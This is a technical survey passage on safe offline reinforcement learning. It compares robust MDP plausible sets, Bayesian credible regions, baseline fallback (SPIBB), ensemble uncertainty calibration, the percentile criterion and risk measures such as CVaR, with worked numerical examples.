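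The choice of distance can also impose the same assumption. KL sets that put the candidate environment first in the divergence exclude outcomes that have zero probability in the nominal model. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (2026) notes that chi-square sets also exclude these outcomes, whereas sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance allow them. *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty* (2022) suggests KL sets for users who are confident that they know which outcomes are possible.

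### Actions missing from the log

If the log has no record of an action in some state, the frequentist set for that state-action pair contains every distribution over next states. The worst of these leads to the worst state with certainty. The Bayesian credible region is the same as the prior's, because there are no data to update the prior.

A planner that uses the posterior mean can be too optimistic about untried actions. Under a uniform prior, it treats an untried action as equally likely to lead to any state. If 19 of 20 states are worth 1 and the last is worth 0, the planner values the action at 0.95, although it has no data on it.

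The nominal model has no estimate for a state-action pair that never appears in the data, because the observed frequency is zero divided by zero. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) disable the action in the estimated model, so the planner can't choose it. Algorithms that can collect more data often encourage untried actions instead. One that Taleghan and colleagues describe gives an untried action the highest possible value so that the learner will try it. A learner with only a fixed log couldn't correct that value if it were too high, because it can't collect new data.

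A learner can rule out some actions without trying them. Engelen and colleagues assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. They calculate upper and lower bounds on each action's value by assuming that every transition goes to the best possible next state or to the worst. If an untried action is worth at most 3 and another action in the same state is worth at least 4, the learner can discard the untried one without any data.

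### How much of the environment must the log cover?

Guarantees in offline learning rest on coverage conditions, which state where the log must contain data. The most demanding kind requires enough records of every action in every state. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a version based on the same union bound as the Hoeffding set. If every count satisfies

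n(s,a) ≥ 8 Vmax² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · log( 2 S A 2^S / δ )

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy in the nominal model earns within ζ of the best possible return. Vmax is the largest possible return in absolute value. They test their methods on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, where γ is 0.95 and the return is at most 1. For ζ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the condition asks for 8.2 million records of each of the 100 state-action pairs.

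A robust planner can make do with a weaker condition, because it needs good data only on what some good policy does. Let L(π) be a policy's worst return over the plausible set and R(π) its true return, and suppose the set contains the true environment. If the planner chooses π̂, then for any other policy π,

R(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The first inequality holds because a policy's worst-case value can't exceed its true value, and the second because π̂ has the highest worst-case value. So π̂ falls short of π by at most R(π) − L(π), which depends on how accurately the environment can be estimated from the log at the states and actions π visits, not on gaps elsewhere. A nominal planner has no such guarantee, since overestimating the value of a single barely sampled action can lead it to reject a policy that the log covers well.

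The usual measure of a policy's coverage is the largest ratio, across state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the log. If a good policy takes an action in 50% of steps and the action appears in 1% of the log, the ratio is 50, and the log has roughly a fiftieth of the useful data its size suggests. If the action never appears in the log, the ratio is infinite and guarantees based on it provide no useful bound. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline theory typically assumes coverage of good actions, and that how it applies to policies that could discover good actions missing from the log remains largely open.

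### Falling back on a known policy

In many applications, the log comes from a policy that is already running. Laroche and colleagues use this policy, the baseline, as a fallback in SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping). If a state-action pair has fewer records than a user-set threshold N, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest value in the nominal model.

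For example, suppose the baseline takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the log has 50, 30 and 2 records of them. With N = 10, action C keeps its probability of 0.2 and the better of A and B gets 0.8. The learner doesn't have to estimate how bad C might be, because it takes C exactly as often as the baseline would in that state. An action that the baseline never takes and that isn't in the log keeps a probability of zero.

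The guarantee is relative to the baseline. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy earns at least the baseline's return minus

ζ = 4 Vmax / (1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · log( 2 S A 2^S / δ ) ) − (estimated improvement)

where the last term is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the nominal model. Unlike the earlier condition, this one requires no minimum count for every pair, because N is the user's choice. But the numbers are discouraging. On the 5 × 5 grid with N = 20, a value that Laroche and colleagues use, the first term is 128, while no policy can earn more than 1. The best later bound that Engelen and colleagues give brings this down to about 63.

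In practice, as they note, users usually pick N by hand and then calculate the permitted loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says the guarantee requires substantial data. *More for Less* (2023) shows how to get guarantees from far fewer samples without changing the algorithm, but at thresholds like 20, the support for SPIBB still comes from experiments.

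Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times with new datasets, using a baseline that earned 0.4 where the best policy earned 0.6. They measured average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. Nominal planning beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two records of them. The robust MDP did even worse, with policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, instead of going to the goal. SPIBB stayed above the baseline in nearly all settings, except some with low thresholds and very small datasets.

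How well a fallback works depends on the baseline policy. On random 50-state environments with a poor baseline, nominal planning did better than SPIBB on small datasets, on average and in the worst runs. With a very good baseline, only SPIBB remained safe. A looser version of SPIBB, which may take an under-sampled action less often than the baseline but never more often, has no guarantee, but it was usually safer and performed better than the original. The learner must also know the baseline, although *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for a baseline estimated from the logged data.

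### Networks as stand-ins for posterior samples

Counts stop working when the state is a list of continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, because the log almost never contains the same state twice. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which each record of the same action adds between 0 and 1 to the total, depending on how close its state is to the one being assessed. This worked well there, but the distance measure acts as a prior because it determines which records are treated as evidence about which states.

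For larger problems, the common approach is to train several neural networks on the same log to predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights and often see the data in a different order. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) treats such an ensemble as an approximate posterior in which each of the N networks has probability 1/N. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the networks' disagreement, which is the standard deviation of their mean predictions for a given state and action.

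Training pushes all the networks towards the same answer where the log has plenty of data, but their answers can differ elsewhere. Ni, Derman and colleagues show this with two slot-machine arms, only one of which is in the log. The networks' answers differed little for that arm and about ten times as much for the other.

The ensemble's disagreement about the second arm contains no information about that arm, because the log has no data on it. Suppose each network is just two numbers, one estimate per arm, and each number starts at a random value with a standard deviation of 0.3. Training on the first arm never changes the second number, so the spread for the second arm stays at 0.3. If the starting values had a standard deviation of 0.03, the apparent uncertainty about the second arm would be a tenth as large with the same data. If each network used a single number for both arms, the networks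 would agree about the second arm as closely as about the first.

In a real network, initialisation and architecture act as an unstated prior. Where there are no data, that prior determines the answer, just as the choice between Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.01, 0.99) did. Its effect is harder to trace, because few users could say what a given weight initialisation implies about an unseen disaster, while they can read this directly from a Beta prior.

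Small ensembles also miss improbable environments. If a dangerous type of environment has a posterior probability of 10%, five independent posterior samples will all miss it 59% of the time, and then no rule for using those samples, however pessimistic, can guard against it.

Worse, the networks can all agree and be wrong. Suppose a walking robot's log comes entirely from dry floors and the state doesn't record the surface. Every network will predict dry-floor friction on ice, with little disagreement, because nothing in the inputs marks the situation as new. More networks of the same design would not help, because disagreement reflects uncertainty about a model's parameters and is a poor measure of errors that all the models share.

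Two algorithms from 2020 made ensembles a standard tool of offline learning. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty u:

r(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

In MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, the learned model sends the learner to a "HALT" state with a very large penalty if the networks' disagreement about a state and action exceeds a cut-off. MOPO and MOReL both resemble methods for small environments. MOPO's penalty acts like a radius that grows where data are scarce, and MOReL's cut-off is like SPIBB's threshold, except that crossing it leads to a penalty instead of a known policy.

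A cut-off on ensemble disagreement works if the disagreement correctly ranks states and actions by how wrong the model is, and if someone chooses the right cut-off. A penalty based on disagreement gives a guarantee only if it is at least as large as the harm the model's error could do, so the size of the disagreement matters too.

### Right order, wrong size

Recent tests suggest that ensembles rank errors well but estimate their size poorly. In the most detailed test, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined the released code and trained model of a system for a four-legged robot. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) introduced that system, which uses disagreement among five predictors as a MOPO-style penalty.

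Disagreement ranked forecasts well by their actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when the model forecast up to 100 steps ahead. It was also a better guide to error than the number of steps ahead.

The ensemble's spread was far too small. If errors followed a bell curve with this spread as its standard deviation, 68% of them would be no larger than the spread. The actual share was 16% at one step and 4.6% at 100 steps. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large at one step, 31 times at 100 steps and 42 times at 368. A user could correct for a constant factor by adjusting λ, but no single λ can correct for a factor that grows with the length of the forecast.

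Singh attributes part of the problem to the design. Each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can differ only in how they process the shared part's output. The released code also feeds all five the same averaged prediction at each step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each predictor continue from its own forecasts raised the share at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%. Singh also trained models with fully separate networks, which reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8, although they had more parameters in total. Even at one step, no ensemble in the study had a spread large enough to account for its errors.

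The system's estimate of the environment's randomness failed for a different reason. Each predictor outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training minimizes the squared difference between a random draw from that distribution and the observed value y. The expected loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is always lowest when σ is zero. The predictors therefore learn to output a σ near zero, however random the environment is.

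This result comes from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and Singh trained no policy, so how much the errors would reduce reward is unknown. The released model's original training data are also unrecorded, so some or all of the test data may have resembled them. But other work supports a similar conclusion. *UNIQ* (2026) treats ensemble disagreement as a reliable signal of unfamiliar inputs, but rescales it because its size depends on the task. Ensembles may not be the best source of uncertainty estimates. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) compared ensembles with autoregressive networks, which predict the next state one component at a time, on accuracy, calibration and long forecasts. It found that the autoregressive networks could beat an ensemble baseline on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

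The obvious repair is to rescale the ensemble's spread. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine of the ten recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of errors within one spread close to 68%, but at 100 steps only 84% fell within two spreads, compared with 95% for a bell curve. Large errors were still more common than the ensemble implied, and those matter most to a learner guarding against disasters. For models tested on episodes they had never seen, the multipliers passed only 72 of 180 checks. Even those episodes came from the same robot walking on the same flat ground. Fitting a multiplier requires comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can't be done for situations the log doesn't cover.

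## Must the plausible set contain the true environment?

The confidence and credible regions described so far aim to contain the true environment. This is enough to make a return estimate safe, but it isn't necessary. In the running example, the 90% credible region from a uniform prior and ten transitions guarantees a value of 0.21. But the value of acting is the probability of reaching s3, and the posterior probability that this is at least 0.29 is 90%. A learner could therefore plan with a set containing only one environment, in which s3 has probability 0.29. Its estimate would be just as safe and considerably higher, even though the posterior probability that this environment is exactly the true one is zero.

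### What a safe estimate needs

Russel and Petrik make this precise with a lemma. Let v̂ be the robust value function of the chosen policy, and write p·v for the expected value Σ p(s′) v(s′). The estimate is safe if, in every state s, with a the action the policy takes there,

min over p in P(s,a) of p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂

where p* is the true probability vector. If this holds, then one Bellman update of v̂ in the true environment gives values at least as high as v̂. A second update can't lower them again, because better next states never make the current state worse. Repeating the update converges to the policy's true value function, which must therefore be at least v̂ everywhere.

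If the set contains p*, the inequality holds automatically, but it also holds for every other value function, including ones that no planner would ever compute. Three guarantees of decreasing strength make the difference clear:

Credible region: Pr( min p·v ≤ p*·v for every v | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

Each value function separately: Pr( min p·v ≤ p*·v | D ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every v

Computed value function only: Pr( min p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

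With δ = 10%, the first line allows failures in a single 10% of environments, shared by all value functions. The second lets each value function fail in a different 10%, so the set can be smaller. The third ignores all value functions but one. (For an MDP with many states and actions, each pair gets only a share of δ, as before.)

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, built sets on the second guarantee for one-off decisions, such as how much stock to order. For constraints that are concave in the unknown parameters, many popular sets based on confidence regions are larger than necessary by a factor that grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters. The advantage of Gupta's smaller sets depends on concavity, and the paper gives a convex quadratic constraint for which it disappears.

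This matters for planning over several steps. The expected value of one step qualifies because it is linear in the transition probabilities, but a return over two steps may not. In the earlier example where success had probability θ(1 − θ), requiring a minimum chance of success gives a convex quadratic constraint. Using the Bellman recursion avoids this difficulty because it handles one step at a time.

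### Why the shortcut depends on the prior

The planner computes a value function, v̂, from the data. The Bayesian guarantee holds the data fixed, so v̂ is fixed too and can be treated like any value function chosen in advance. In the frequentist guarantee the data vary, so v̂ varies with them, as do the estimated probabilities, which come from the same data. A limit that is safe in 90% of datasets for each fixed v may therefore be safe in fewer than 90% when v changes with the dataset.

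Suppose an action leads to each of 20 next states with equal probability and the log has 100 transitions. A value function gives 1 to ten of these states and 0 to the rest, so the action's true value is 0.5. If the ten states are chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% lower limit equal to their observed share minus 0.107. If they are instead the ten states that appeared most often, their observed share averages about 0.67. The limit then averages about 0.56 and exceeds the true value of 0.5 in almost every dataset.

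A planner doesn't choose its value function to fit the logged data like this, but a frequentist proof still has to rule out a harmful dependence between the two. The standard L1 set does so by covering all 2^S groups of states. Azar and colleagues avoided the need to cover every group by working with the optimal value function, which doesn't depend on the sample. In the running example, the values of 0, 0 and 1 were also given in advance, so a frequentist can use the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.27 instead of the L1 set's 0.03.

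In a particular environment, selecting states by how often they appeared can also push the Bayesian limit above the true value. With a uniform prior over the 20 next states, the 10% posterior quantile for the total probability of the ten most frequent states is about 0.59, while the true value is 0.5. The guarantee still holds because it averages over environments drawn from the prior. Under a uniform prior, 20 nearly equal probabilities are very rare, and in a typical environment the states that appear most often are more probable. The shortcut therefore relies on the prior more heavily than a credible region does, since a narrower set leaves less room for the prior to be wrong.

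Gupta proves that, under mild conditions, decisions made with the smaller Bayesian sets also satisfy the true constraint with high frequentist probability as the sample grows.

### Fitting the set to the value function

A planner that wants a set tailored to v̂ faces a circular problem, because v̂ depends on the set and the set depends on v̂. Russel and Petrik get around it with RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), the method that gave tighter estimates than credible regions in their experiments. It keeps a short list of value functions that might turn out to be the right one:

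1. Start the list with some initial value function, such as that of the nominal model.
2. For each state-action pair and each v on the list, compute p·v for many posterior samples and find the limit g(v) that all but a share δ/(SA) of them reach. Any p with p·v ≤ g(v) is pessimistic enough for v.
3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that includes at least one pessimistic enough p for every v on the list. The centre is free to move, and a linear program finds both centre and radius.
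4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets. If they are also pessimistic enough for the resulting v̂, stop. Otherwise add v̂ to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the inequality in the lemma fails for each state-action pair with probability at most δ/(SA). By the union bound, the probability that it fails for any pair is at most δ, so the estimate is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

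Russel and Petrik illustrate step 3 with the posterior from the running example and two value functions, (0, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0). At 90% the limits are about 0.29 and 0.55. The smallest ball that reaches both has a radius of 0.16, compared with 0.51 for the credible region. One possible centre, (0.08, 0.55, 0.37), is at an L1 distance of 0.70 from the true probabilities, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). So the set excludes the truth by a wide margin, and it also excludes the posterior mean. Its worst-case values are still safe, because they are below the true values of 0.5 and 0.8.

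The same set would be dangerous with a different value function. If s2 had value 1 and every other state had value 0, the worst case in the set would be 0.47, which is higher than the true value of 0.2. Step 4 therefore has to check the value function that the planner computes.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, so Russel and Petrik suggest stopping after a set number of rounds and using the ordinary credible region for any pair that still fails the check. The benefit of RSVF depends on the prior, and they note that it is easy to construct examples where the benefit is arbitrarily large or small.

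### Working with the percentile directly

The underlying goal has a name, the percentile criterion, from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Choose the policy π and the number y that solve

maximise y subject to Pr( R(π) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ

where R(π) is the policy's return in the unknown environment. With δ = 5%, the learner wants the policy whose return is highest at the fifth percentile of the posterior. Finance calls this number the value-at-risk, or VaR. Setting δ to zero gives the worst case over every environment the posterior allows, and 50% gives the median.

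This problem is NP-hard, a result Behzadian and colleagues credit to Delage and Mannor. A robust MDP is an easier problem whose optimal value never exceeds the best achievable percentile, so a good plausible set brings the two values close together.

Elita Lobo and colleagues, in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do away with the explicit set. They put the percentile inside the Bellman recursion:

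v(s) ← max over a of VaR_α[ Σ p(s′) ( r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ) ]

Here p is drawn from the posterior, r(s,a,s′) is a reward that may depend on the next state, and VaR_α is the largest number that the bracketed quantity equals or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. In practice, the algorithm computes the bracketed quantity for each posterior sample, sorts the results and takes the α-quantile. Repeating this over all states converges to a unique value function.

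If α = δ/S, then with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the values computed for any one policy are no higher than the true values in all S states at once. This guarantee applies to the chosen policy because the data determine it. The union bound therefore has to cover only S state-action pairs, while a credible region has to cover all S × A. But the quantile is still extreme, so the result depends heavily on a few posterior samples, much as a credible region's radius does.

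The method never builds a set, but it is equivalent to a robust MDP whose set contains, for each state and action, every p whose expected value is at least the α-quantile. This set has posterior probability 1 − α, so it is technically a credible region. But a single p on its boundary has zero posterior probability and would give the same worst case, so the estimate doesn't depend on whether the set contains the true p.

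### An example with one bad outcome

A small example shows how much this can matter. An action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with means of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05, and the learner wants 80% confidence. From 100 posterior samples, Lobo and colleagues obtain a credible region with an L1 radius of 0.277. The worst distribution in this region gives the −1 state a probability of 0.18, so the guaranteed return is 0.025, compared with the 0.17 they report for the percentile itself.

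The return is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q is the probability of the bad state and has a Beta(1, 20) posterior. The probability that q exceeds x is (1 − x)²⁰, which equals 20% at x = 0.0773. The exact percentile is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.0773, or 0.153.

Sampling error probably explains why the reported figure is higher. With 100 samples, the estimated percentile has a standard error of about 0.012, so 0.17 is well within the expected variation. A normal approximation would give 0.143, so it can't be the cause. The error bound in the same paper implies that getting within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 samples. An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate because it raises the guarantee above what the posterior supports.

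The much larger gap, between 0.153 and 0.025, comes from the shape of the credible region. Most of the posterior's spread is between the first two states, which give the same reward. That spread can't change the return, but it determines the radius of the L1 ball. Because the ball has the same radius in every direction, including towards the bad state, the learner guards against an 18% chance of reaching that state, although the posterior probability of a chance that high is less than 2%.

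Behzadian and colleagues, who devised the example, report an even lower guarantee of −0.06 for an ordinary credible region. That guarantee would correspond to a region with a radius of about 0.40, which would hold more than 90% of the posterior instead of 80%.

### How much too wide is a credible region?

The excess grows with the number of states. Suppose there are enough data for the posterior to be approximately normal. To bound the expected value of one fixed value function at level α, the learner has to go Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations below the mean, where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. At 95% confidence, this is 1.645 standard deviations, regardless of the number of states.

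A credible region must instead hold 95% of the posterior in all S − 1 dimensions at once, and in high dimensions nearly all of a bell curve's probability is far from its centre. Adapting a theorem of Gupta's, Lobo and colleagues show that any credible region is too wide in at least one direction by a factor of at least

√( χ²(S − 1, 1 − α) ) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

where χ²(S − 1, 1 − α) is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor grows like √S.

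| States | Factor at α = 5% | Factor at α = 5%/S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 4.95 | 2.99 |

The middle column shows the usual comparison. The last column uses the stricter level needed for a 95% guarantee over the whole environment. The excess is smaller there, but it is still a factor of three with 50 states.

An ellipsoid that extends 1.645 standard deviations in every direction is wide enough to protect any single value function at 95%. With five states it contains only 39% of the posterior probability, and with 50 states it contains almost none. A requirement that the set contain the true environment would therefore rule out this ellipsoid, even though it gives the 95% protection for whichever value function the data produce.

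But the theorem proves only that a credible region is too wide in some direction. That direction need not be the one in which the values differ, so a credible region with the right shape could still give a tight estimate.

### Reshaping the set

Behzadian and colleagues take this middle course. They keep a set that holds 1 − δ of the posterior but change its shape. They define the span of a set along a value function as the largest difference in expected value between any two members. If the set contains the true environment, the robust return falls short of the best achievable percentile by at most the largest span over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. A set with a large volume can therefore reduce the return only slightly if its span is small.

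To reduce the span, they replace the L1 distance with a weighted version, Σ w(s′) |p(s′) − p̄(s′)|. A next state gets a high weight if its value is far from the median, so the set allows little movement of probability towards very good or very bad states and more among ordinary ones. The algorithm first solves the nominal model to get approximate values, computes the weights from them, and then adjusts the radius until the reshaped set again holds enough of the posterior. In the three-outcome example, this halves the span and raises the guarantee from −0.06 to 0.16. (No set that holds 80% of the posterior can guarantee more than the exact 0.153, so that figure too must include some sampling or rounding error.)

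The table shows the effect on their five test problems at 95% confidence. As before, each number is the gap between the guaranteed return and the best nominal return, divided by the best nominal return, so lower is better.

| Problem | Credible region, ordinary | Credible region, reshaped | Confidence region, ordinary | Confidence region, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
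| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Reshaping reduced the gap by a factor of 2.8 on average for credible regions and 1.6 for confidence regions. On cart-pole, a prior made almost no difference until the set was reshaped, and only the reshaped credible region gave a useful guarantee.

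The learner can reshape the set without a prior, but the frequentist theorems require weights that don't depend on the data used to set the radius. It therefore has to choose the weights from a separate dataset, for the same reason that it can't treat v̂ as fixed. Outside reinforcement learning, *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets* (Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2023) also uses the structure of the cost to design the set.

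### Tests of the percentile method

Lobo and colleagues compared their method with both kinds of credible region on RiverSwim, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, and a pest-control problem with 50 states and five actions. They ran two versions of the pest-control problem, with different numbers of posterior samples. The table gives the return at the fifth percentile of the test environments, so higher is better. The "soft-robust" method aims for a high average return over the posterior and offers no guarantee about the worst cases.

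| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pests, small version | Pests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile (VaR) update | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible region, ordinary L1 | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Credible region, reshaped L1 | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

On RiverSwim, the percentile update and the two credible regions are too close to separate, since the interval around the percentile update's result is ±5.1. On the inventory problem, reshaping the set recovers nearly all of the gain, and the soft-robust method does slightly better than either. The percentile update clearly outperforms every credible region on pest control. At a lower confidence level of 70%, the soft-robust method overtakes the percentile update on RiverSwim and one of the pest problems.

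These tests assumed that the learner's beliefs were correct. Lobo and colleagues simulated a dataset, computed a posterior from it under Dirichlet priors, and drew both the training and the test environments from that posterior. The test environments were new, but they came from the same distribution that the learner had planned for. The results therefore show how well each method uses a correct posterior, but not what happens when the prior is wrong, which is when having less slack should hurt a method's performance most.

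### Every state at its worst together

Fitting the set to the value function removes one source of excess caution. A rectangular set still causes excess caution because it allows every state to be as bad as possible at the same time.

Suppose a policy passes through ten states in turn. In each state, its action earns a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, and about 22 records give a roughly normal posterior for that probability, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The policy's expected total reward then has a posterior mean of 5. If the errors in the ten states are independent, they partly cancel, so the posterior standard deviation of this total is 0.32. Its fifth percentile, which the percentile criterion uses, is 4.48.

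The percentile update doesn't account for this cancellation because it takes a low quantile in each state and adds the results. With ten states and 95% confidence, the union bound sets α to 0.5%, so each probability drops to 0.24 and the guaranteed total is 2.42. Without the union bound, using the fifth percentile in every state would still give only 3.36, although the chance that all ten probabilities are that low together is about one in ten trillion.

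The answer changes if the errors are linked. If one unknown probability governed all ten states, the errors would not cancel, and the true fifth percentile of the total would be exactly 3.36. Most of the caution in a rectangular set would then be justified. Hierarchical and parametric priors create such links, so how much unnecessary caution a rectangular set adds depends on the same assumptions that let the learner pool its data. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores these correlations, and they see no tractable percentile update that would include them.

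### Capping the number of bad states

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, keep a separate plausible set for each state but let the opponent change the parameters of at most D states from their nominal values. Setting D to zero gives nominal planning, and setting it to the number of states gives the usual rectangular problem. In the ten-state example, D = 3 would give 4.23, much closer to the true percentile than 2.42.

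They also show how to choose D. If each state deviates independently with probability αₛ, the number of deviating states is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

m + (L/3) ( 1 + √(1 + 18m/L) ), with m = Σ αₛ and L = log(1/δ)

For 100 states that each deviate with probability 5%, this means guarding against deviations in 11 states at 95% confidence (the exact binomial figure is 9). A rectangular set would guard against deviations in all 100. The method needs no prior over the size or form of the deviations, only an idea of how often they occur.

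A budget that limits how many states can deviate fits occasional shocks better than estimation error. After a finite number of transitions, nearly every estimated probability is slightly wrong, so nearly every state would count as deviating. Mannor, Mebel and Xu extend the model to "fractional" deviations, where a small deviation uses only part of the budget.

The drawback is computational, and it depends on when the opponent chooses which states deviate. In the non-adaptive version, the opponent chooses them before the process starts, and they stay fixed. This matches batch learning, where the true probabilities are unknown but don't change. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, even if each state's plausible set is just a line segment. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

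In the adaptive version, the opponent decides at each step whether to spend part of its budget, and the planner sees when it does. The planner can then work backwards from the end, keeping track of the number d of deviations still available:

v(s,d) = max over a of min { nominal value with d left, worst value over the set with d − 1 left }

Once the budget is used up, only the nominal value applies. Computation grows in proportion to D, which is usually manageable. A 2026 introduction to the field, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats this version as a game in which both players see every move.

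But the adaptive version assumes that the learner can recognise a deviation. That is reasonable for a storm on a helicopter's route or a market crash, two of the examples Mannor, Mebel and Xu give, but not for a transition probability that is 0.4 when the model has 0.5, since no single transition reveals the difference. The adaptive opponent is also stronger. If an action may lead to either of two states and the budget allows one deviation, this opponent can wait to see which state the process reaches and use the deviation there, while a fixed environment could deviate in only one of them.

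The problem can be hard even with few environments to consider. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) studies finite-horizon problems in which the opponent chooses between two complete sets of transition probabilities. Finding the best policy is NP-hard if the policy may depend only on the current state and time and may not randomise. Allowing it to randomise makes the search continuous, but a method that improves the policy step by step can then get stuck at a suboptimal one. A learner that has narrowed its uncertainty to two environments may therefore still be unable to compute the policy with the best worst-case return, even though the rectangular version, which contains far more environments, is easy to solve.

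## Should a learner guard against the worst plausible environment or average over them?

Robust planning and the percentile criterion both score a policy by how it performs in bad environments. A learner with a posterior could instead score the policy by its average return over all environments. The two approaches can recommend opposite behaviour.

Suppose a learner has ten steps and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step in every environment. The risky action gives 1 per step in good environments and 0 in bad ones. The posterior probability of a good environment is 90%. Rewards are deterministic, so trying the risky action once reveals whether the environment is good or bad. The learner can then stick with the action that has the higher reward.

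| Policy | Return if good (90%) | Return if bad (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Try risky once, then adapt | 10 | 4.5 | 9.45 |

Trying once earns 5 more than always playing safe in a good environment and 0.5 less in a bad one. A worst-case planner still plays safe, because its lowest possible return is 5 if it plays safe and 4.5 if it tries once.

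### Five ways to score a policy

A posterior over environments gives each policy a distribution of expected returns, one for each environment. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows that most existing approaches differ mainly in how they turn this distribution into a single score.

Averaging suits a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk, or who faces many unrelated unknown environments, so that good and bad luck cancel out. Having many customers in one environment isn't enough, as the mail-order data showed.

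A percentile suits someone who has to meet a target, because it doesn't depend on how far the return falls short when the target is missed. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) does depend on this, because it is the mean return over a chosen share of environments, those with the lowest returns. If that share is 100%, CVaR equals the average, and as the share shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

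Entropic risk uses every environment but gives bad returns exponentially more weight:

−(1/β) log E[ exp(−βR) ]

Here R is the policy's return, E is the average over the posterior, and β sets the degree of caution. The criterion approaches the average as β nears zero and the worst case as β becomes very large. It assumes that a decision-maker's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much they already have. The right β depends on the units of the return, so a value chosen for dollars is wrong for cents.

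The worst case ignores probabilities altogether. It requires a decision about which environments are plausible, but not about how plausible each one is.

| Criterion | Always safe | Always risky | Try once, then adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 9 | 9.45 |
| 20th percentile | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 5th percentile | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mean of worst 20% | 5 | 5 | 7.25 |
| Mean of worst 5% | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
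| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Worst case | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The 20th percentile is the same for the last two policies, and it would be even if always playing risky lost a million in a bad environment. Adapting scores best under CVaR as long as the worst share averaged is more than 11%, and under entropic risk for any β below about 4.6, so only a very cautious decision-maker would never try the risky action.

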